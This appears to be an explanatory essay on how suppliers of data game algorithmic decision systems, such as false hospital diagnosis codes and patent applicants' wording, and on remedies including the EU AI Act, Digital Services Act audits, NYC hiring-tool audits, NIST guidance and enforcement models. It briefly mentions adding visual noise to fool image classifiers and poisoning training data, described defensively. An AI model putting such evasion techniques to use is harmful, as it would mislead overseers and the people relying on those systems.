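At the patent office, AI tools help classify applications and search for earlier inventions. Applicants have long worded their applications to reach units that grant more patents. An applicant could now add visual noise to a drawing to make the software misclassify it, a technique that has worked on leading image models.

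The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, was developing a tool to predict which investment advisers might be committing fraud. The tool analyses the disclosure forms that advisers submit. An adviser who knew which phrases raised suspicion could leave them out and avoid closer attention without becoming any more honest.

Engstrom and colleagues worry that large firms would benefit most, because they can hire computer scientists to work out how a tool behaves. Enforcement would then fall more heavily on small firms. Secrecy might make this worse, since only firms with enough money could still learn the rule.

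Contractors can add to the problem. Commercial suppliers provided about a third of the 157 AI uses in the survey. The company that supplied the patent office's classification tool also sold services to patent applicants and advertised its experience with the office. A company in this position has a reason to sell what it knows to applicants who can pay and to keep it from everyone else as a trade secret, though the study doesn't show that this company leaked anything. An agency that relies on secrecy would need to restrict what its contractors can sell, as well as what it publishes itself.

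### What the remedies cost

Engstrom and colleagues discuss several ways to reduce gaming and conclude that none is a complete solution. The table combines their warnings with Bambauer and Zarsky's, and adds drawbacks that follow from how each remedy works.

| Remedy | How it reduces gaming | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A more complex model | People find it harder to see which changes would help | Honest applicants also find decisions harder to understand and challenge |
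| Periodic changes | Knowledge of the rule goes out of date | The best-funded groups can keep up when others can't |
| Randomness | A false record doesn't reliably pay off | Identical applicants can get different decisions |
| Traits people can't easily change | People have less to manipulate | Errors may fall on people in poor areas or low-paid jobs |
| Adversarial training, in which the model practises against attempts to fool it | The model learns to resist known tricks | The model may be harder to explain, and new tricks may still work |
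| Sanctions | Cheating becomes riskier | Detecting violations is difficult and expensive |
| No algorithm | People have no model to reverse-engineer | The agency loses any gains in speed, accuracy or consistency |

The fourth remedy shows that protecting a rule from gaming can make it less useful. An insurer could pay hospitals according to patients' ages, which are hard to falsify, and ignore diagnoses. But it would then underpay hospitals whose patients are unusually ill for their age, and those hospitals might avoid such patients.

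Sanctions don't make the model less transparent, so they are attractive where an agency can check the facts. The patent office already penalises applicants who breach their duties of disclosure and good faith. Not using an algorithm makes most sense when each improvement would be expensive, add little accuracy and provoke a new round of gaming. In other cases, Engstrom and colleagues say, an agency should tolerate some gaming for the sake of transparency.

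They also suggest that publishing technical details may suit systems that allocate welfare benefits better than systems that choose whom to investigate. This distinction is a useful starting point, because people who know how an agency selects its targets can avoid detection. But manipulation of the Colombian poverty score, which was used to allocate benefits, rose sharply after officials received the formula. Before publishing a rule, an agency should also ask who writes the records and whether anyone independent checks them.

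### Engstrom's later view

By 2024, Engstrom was more sceptical that new disclosure requirements would solve these problems. He argues that automation both causes and corrects errors, so lawmakers are unlikely to agree on sweeping rules for it. He also warns that parties with more resources make better use of accountability procedures. A large firm can pay lawyers and analysts to study a published model and contest its results, just as it can pay computer scientists to reverse-engineer a secret one. Disclosure alone therefore doesn't remove the advantage that worried him and his colleagues in 2020.

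Engstrom adds that much of the secrecy around government systems comes from legal choices rather than technical complexity. US courts, for example, rarely review how an agency chooses its enforcement targets. Many of the systems that caused public scandals were simple sets of instructions that an agency could have printed on paper. Cofone and Strandburg argue that complexity discourages gaming, but systems this simple get little protection from it.

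A simple published rule can still work if the agency checks the facts. The US Social Security Administration adopted a chart for disability claims that shows how a claimant's circumstances determine the result, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 1983. Anyone can read the chart, but a judge hears evidence about the claimant's disability and past work before applying it.

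## Laws, standards and inspection regimes

Most AI laws place duties on the companies that build and use the systems, but few on the people who supply the data. A hospital that submits false diagnosis codes may commit fraud, but it probably doesn't break the European Union's AI Act. Laws that require audits often let the audited company choose the auditor and the data. Field studies of pollution and taxes suggest that taking those choices away from the company can make reports much more honest.

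### The EU AI Act's duties on vendors and users

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists many of these by use, including systems that assess people's credit, screen job applicants or decide who is eligible for public benefits and health care. These uses mostly concern decisions about individuals. A model that decides whether an insurer covers a patient's treatment would probably be high-risk, but a model that only sets hospitals' payments or selects companies for inspection might not be.

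The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the law, defines the provider as the organisation that develops a system and puts its name on it, and the deployer as the organisation that uses it. In the claims example, the vendor is the provider, the insurer is the deployer, and the hospitals are neither.

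According to the European Commission's page on *Article 10*, the provider's data management must cover where the data came from, how people labelled and cleaned them, and what the provider assumes they measure. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. The duty on assumptions is the most relevant to the problem of proxies. A vendor that assumes diagnosis codes measure illness must state that assumption, and a regulator can then ask why it trusts the hospitals' codes.

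The provider must also look for biases, especially where a system's outputs influence its later inputs, as in the retraining loop. But this duty covers only biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. A bias that leads to overpaying a hospital chain might not qualify unless it also harms patients.

*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which is an attack on the training data. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" may not cover a hospital, which has permission to submit claims, or a vendor, which is not a third party to its own system. A lawyer could reply that nobody authorises false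 claims, and that the sentence on data poisoning doesn't specify who the attacker must be. No court has had to settle the question, because the duty does not yet apply.

Legal and technical writers usually separate attacks from natural changes in the data. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) gives a new X-ray machine and feedback loops as causes of natural change. A hospital's gaming of an AI system fits neither category well, because it is deliberate but involves no break-in.

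Article 15 also requires providers to reduce feedback loops in systems that continue to learn after sale. A vendor that retrains its model once a year and delivers a new version might argue that its product doesn't continue to learn after sale. Retraining also wouldn't necessarily lead to a new official assessment. Under the definitions in Osborne Clarke's text, a change that the provider planned in its first assessment is not a "substantial modification", even if hospitals' coding has become less honest since then.

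### Human oversight and access for regulators

According to the European Commission's pages on *Article 14* and *Article 26* of the AI Act, providers must design high-risk systems so that people can notice anomalies, override a decision or stop the system. Providers must also help those people stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Deployers must assign oversight to staff with enough competence, training and authority. *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, by Laux and Ruschemeier, describes responsibility for automation bias as divided asymmetrically between providers and deployers.

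Human oversight is more useful against a model's mistakes than against false records. An employee who sees a malnutrition code and a higher payment has no reason to object, because the payment is correct for a malnourished patient. To spot a false code, the employee would need other evidence, such as the patient's weight or later treatment.

Deployers must ensure that input data are relevant and representative, but only as far as they control them, so an insurer could argue that this duty does not cover codes controlled by hospitals. Deployers must also keep a system's logs for an appropriate period of at least six months. An insurer that retrained its system once a year and kept logs for only six months would have deleted half the year's logs by the time it retrained.

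The Act lets national regulators demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data, and in some circumstances its source code. These powers could expose a vendor that had relabelled disputed claims. For most uses in Annex III, however, the vendor assesses its own system before selling it, so a regulator sees the data only if it asks. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* reports that the Commission will now issue guidance and a template for this monitoring by September 2027, instead of a binding template.

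### Penalties and dates

Providers and deployers that break these duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. The limit is €7.5 million or 1% for giving regulators incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request. For small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, the limit is the lower of the two amounts. Each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined, so a public insurer might face no fine.

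The maximum fine for misleading a regulator is lower than the maximum for a serious breach, which gives a company that has already broken the law some reason to lie. A vendor with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €30 million if it admits a serious breach, and up to €40 million in total if it lies and the regulator finds out. If fines are always set at the maximum, lying costs less on average unless the chance of discovery is above 75%. But regulators must consider cooperation and intent when they set a fine, which makes honesty more attractive than this calculation suggests.

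None of the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet, so there is no evidence on whether they reduce manipulation. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for systems listed in Annex III, 16 months later than originally planned. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the change, attributes it to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities and assessment systems.

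### Audit and data access under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act, which already applies, gives overseers more ways to check what a company tells them. It covers online platforms and search engines, so it would apply to Meta's advertising system but not to an insurer's claims model. Its strictest rules are for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

These services must pay for an independent audit every year and give the auditor access to relevant data and premises. Each service chooses its own auditor, but the law excludes firms that recently did related paid work for it and bans fees that depend on the result. The European Commission can demand internal data, require explanations of algorithms and inspect offices. Approved researchers can also get non-public data to study risks such as disinformation, under detailed rules that took effect in October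 2025.

A regulator with this access could draw a random sample from a platform's full records of advertisements instead of searching a public library by keyword. The platform's staff would then gain little by deleting the advertisements that keyword searches find. But the platform still prepares the data, which may be incomplete, as the data Facebook gave Social Science One were. An overseer needs a second source, such as server logs or data from users' devices, to notice missing records.

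The Commission has enforced some of these duties. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for problems with its advertising library and for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### Security guidance written for intruders

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, for voluntary use. It classifies attacks by when they occur and by what the attacker wants, knows and can control. It covers the same three types of poisoning as the laboratory tests, and distinguishes attackers who control the labels from those who don't.

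NIST's categories describe hospitals and dishonest inspectors quite well, but the defences it lists are mostly technical, such as filtering and robust training, and can't show whether a plausible record is true.

In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain published joint guidance on protecting the data that AI systems use. It recommends keeping a secure history of each dataset, digitally signing data, checking suppliers and watching for gradual change in the data (drift). The table compares what four of these measures can do in the claims example.

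| Measure | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Claims from an unknown source | A false code that a real hospital entered |
| Digital signatures | Changes made after the hospital signed a claim | A claim that was false when the hospital signed it |
| Checks on suppliers | A data supplier with poor security | A secure, reputable hospital that gains from exaggeration |
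| Monitoring for drift | A sudden jump in one code | A slow rise across all hospitals |

Provenance records and signatures are designed mainly to detect an intruder or a rogue employee tampering with honestly reported data. They still help against a dishonest supplier, because a hospital that signed a false claim can't easily deny sending it.

Drift monitoring requires no assumption about who caused a change, but its results depend on which years are compared. Suppose hospitals use the malnutrition code 5% more often each year, and the insurer investigates only if a code rises by more than 10% from the year before. The insurer would never investigate, although use of the code would be 63% higher after ten years. Comparing each year with a fixed baseline would trigger an investigation in the second year. The insurer would then have to find out whether patients had become sicker or hospitals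 had become less honest.

### New York City's mandatory hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated tools to assess job applicants unless the tool has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit results and tell applicants about the tool.

The main statistic is the impact ratio, which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US regulators traditionally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, though this is only a rule of thumb.

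The law leaves many choices to employers and vendors. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the city's official guide, explains that:

- The city does not approve auditors. An auditor must not work for the employer or vendor, have helped to make or use the tool, or have a financial interest in either company.
- A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool and coordinate the collection of data.
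- The law doesn't specify which period or region the data must cover, though the summary should explain any limits.
- If the auditor decides that there are too few real records, the audit can use test data, for which the city has set no requirements.
- Auditors can leave a group out of the calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data.
- The law requires no action if the results are bad, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

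For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues searched for every audit published up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no public collection. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software, though the law doesn't cover all such software. Some companies replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address, which erased the earlier results.

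A low number of audits doesn't prove that employers are breaking the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* points out that each company decides for itself whether its tool is covered, partly by judging how much weight the tool has in its decisions. Wright and colleagues called the result of their earlier search "null compliance" because outsiders can't tell an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

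In the 13 reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. This is weak evidence that the tools are fair, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool, redo the audit or decide that the law doesn't apply. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could also hide gaps in many of the audits, though they did not show that any company had manipulated its results. Suppose the tool in the earlier example also rejected 40 women who had not stated their sex. The true selection rate for women would be 40 out of 140, and their impact ratio would be 0.57 instead of 0.8.

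Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's work in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a technology company's article, reports that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 at the same companies. It adds that the city had received only two complaints. Applicants seldom know how a tool scored them, so a system that relies on their complaints will miss most violations. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* (Timko and Schmidt) reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the state's recommendations.

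### What happens when someone else chooses the auditor

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a field experiment that tested a different arrangement in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Under the usual system, each plant chose and paid its own auditor. These auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for airborne particles, but independent measurements put the figure at 59%.

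For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Later they also paid auditors for accuracy. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which change mattered most. Auditing for bias also takes more judgment than measuring pollution. Even so, the experiment is the best evidence here that a mandatory audit can work if the audited company doesn't control the auditor's income.

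### When better monitoring changes a firm's behaviour

A firm can respond to enforcement by changing how it breaks the rules. If auditors start checking malnutrition codes, for example, a hospital chain can exaggerate a different illness. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models this as a repeated game. A regulator commits to a method of detection, and a firm decides whether to do something harmful. If the regulator catches and punishes the firm, the firm can stop or pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again.

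When there is an upper limit on penalties, the game has three possible equilibria, in which neither side gains by changing its strategy:

- In full compliance, the firm never starts.
- In harm until recognition, it breaks the rules until the regulator catches it, then stops.
- In persistent redesign, it changes the violation each time and continues.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how detection speed separates them. Suppose a violation earns a firm $1 million a month, the penalty is $4 million and a redesign costs $2 million. The table gives the firm's average profit in millions of dollars.

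| Average time to detection | Profit from the first violation | Profit from each redesign | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 8 | 6 | Redesigns repeatedly |
| 8 months | 4 | 2 | Redesigns repeatedly |
| 5 months | 1 | −1 | Stops once caught |
| 3 months | −1 | −3 | Complies |

Cutting detection time from 12 months to 8 gives the regulator 50% more cases a year, but the firm never stops causing harm. Redesign becomes unprofitable only when detection takes less than 6 months. Jin and colleagues prove a similar result for AI monitoring. Monitoring can move a firm from persistent redesign to causing harm until it is recognised and then stopping, but only if the regulator invests enough to cross a threshold. A smaller investment can create more work without reducing harm.

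The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. If a redesign costs $0.5 million in the example, detection within five months is no longer enough, because each new version earns an average profit of $0.5 million.

False alarms also matter when people must review each flagged case. Suppose hospitals make 10,000 submissions a month, 50 of which contain a serious violation, and staff can review 100. A system that flags 40 of the violations and 0.5% of the honest submissions produces about 90 alarms, so staff can review them all and find all 40 violations. A more sensitive system might flag 48 violations but also 3% of the honest submissions, producing almost 350 alarms. Staff who reviewed 100 of these at random would find about 14 violations.

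The model is theoretical, and a real regulator may not know where the threshold is. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI*, a law article on the same problem, argues that an agency's success depends on how quickly it learns to recognise new forms of a violation, and that the problem also arises with investment scams. For agencies that lack this ability, Georgetown Law's *Rebooting Administrative Enforcement for the Information Economy* (2026) proposes a board that can produce trial-ready forensic evidence and a bureau to help write and enforce orders to redesign a system.

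### Unannounced checks

When checks are predictable, people may behave well only while they are being checked. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) studied US air monitors that took a reading every sixth day on a published schedule. Satellite data showed that the air was worse on the other days, apparently because people polluted less when the monitors were running.

Surprise visits solve only part of this problem, because staff can change their behaviour once inspectors arrive. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) examined unannounced inspections at US hospitals. Among patients admitted during an inspection week, 7.03% died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% in the weeks before and after. The difference is small and the study did not randomise inspection dates, but it suggests that inspectors see slightly better care than normal. Verification queries avoid this effect as long as they stay concealed.

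Adding random inspections may not be enough either. In another experiment in Gujarat, researchers doubled the inspection rate for some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly, perhaps because the random visits found fewer extreme polluters than visits inspectors chose themselves.

An agency that inspects only those whose records suggest a problem may stop learning about everyone else. In the theoretical model in *Dynamic Monitoring* (Che, Kim and Mierendorff, 2026), past records lose all their value if an inspector thinks only about immediate results. An inspector who also wants fresh information stays vigilant, and people break the rules less often because they expect this. A sensible agency would therefore target most of its checks and choose the rest at random.

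Automated compliance checks can become predictable too. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) models a government that writes its legal requirements into software. The software makes violations easier to detect at first, but officials who take office later can learn exactly what it approves and make improper decisions look lawful.

### Independent data collection

Collecting the same fact from someone with no stake in the decision gives stronger protection. *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment conducted with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 taxpayers. Random audits found almost no evasion on income that employers or banks also reported, but substantial evasion on income that only the taxpayer reported.

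A health insurer could similarly compare diagnosis codes with pharmacy records or laboratory results. However, a laboratory owned by the hospital chain would not be independent, and some diagnoses leave no outside record. The insurer could send its own doctors to examine a sample of patients, but that costs far more than reading claims. China's automatic air monitors are another example of independent data collection.

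### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal what a company knew and intended, which outside measurements rarely show. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Of the cases revealed by someone outside the company's management, employees exposed 17%, more than the financial markets regulator did.

Financial rewards, as well as legal protection, seem to encourage employees to report fraud. Under the US False Claims Act, a person who sues over fraud against the government can receive up to 30% of the money recovered. The law is especially relevant to health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in that industry but only 14% elsewhere, though other differences between industries could explain part of the gap. Rewards can also attract weak accusations.

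The EU's existing whistleblower protections also cover people who report breaches of the AI Act. They shield people from retaliation but don't guarantee a reward. A data scientist at a small vendor might still hesitate, because the employer could easily guess who had reported a breach.

### Sanctions for false data

A penalty deters false reporting only if the chance of paying it is high enough. If a false malnutrition code earns a hospital $4,000 and auditors examine 1% of claims, cheating stays profitable unless the hospital loses at least $400,000 for each false code the auditors find. Few governments would impose such a penalty for one code. In the Danish experiment, letters that threatened an audit made people report more income, so a higher chance of detection can reduce false reporting without a larger fine.

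An insurer can also apply the results of an audit to claims it did not examine. Suppose one hospital chain submitted all 2,000 malnutrition codes in the earlier example, and auditors found that 10 of the 20 they checked were false. The insurer could estimate that 1,000 codes were false and reclaim $4 million, which would remove the whole gain. But with only 20 claims, the estimate has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, and the chain would probably challenge it. Checking 400 claims would reduce the standard error to 2.5 points. The insurer would still need doctors to distinguish false codes from doubtful ones, and evidence of intent if it wanted to accuse the chain of fraud.
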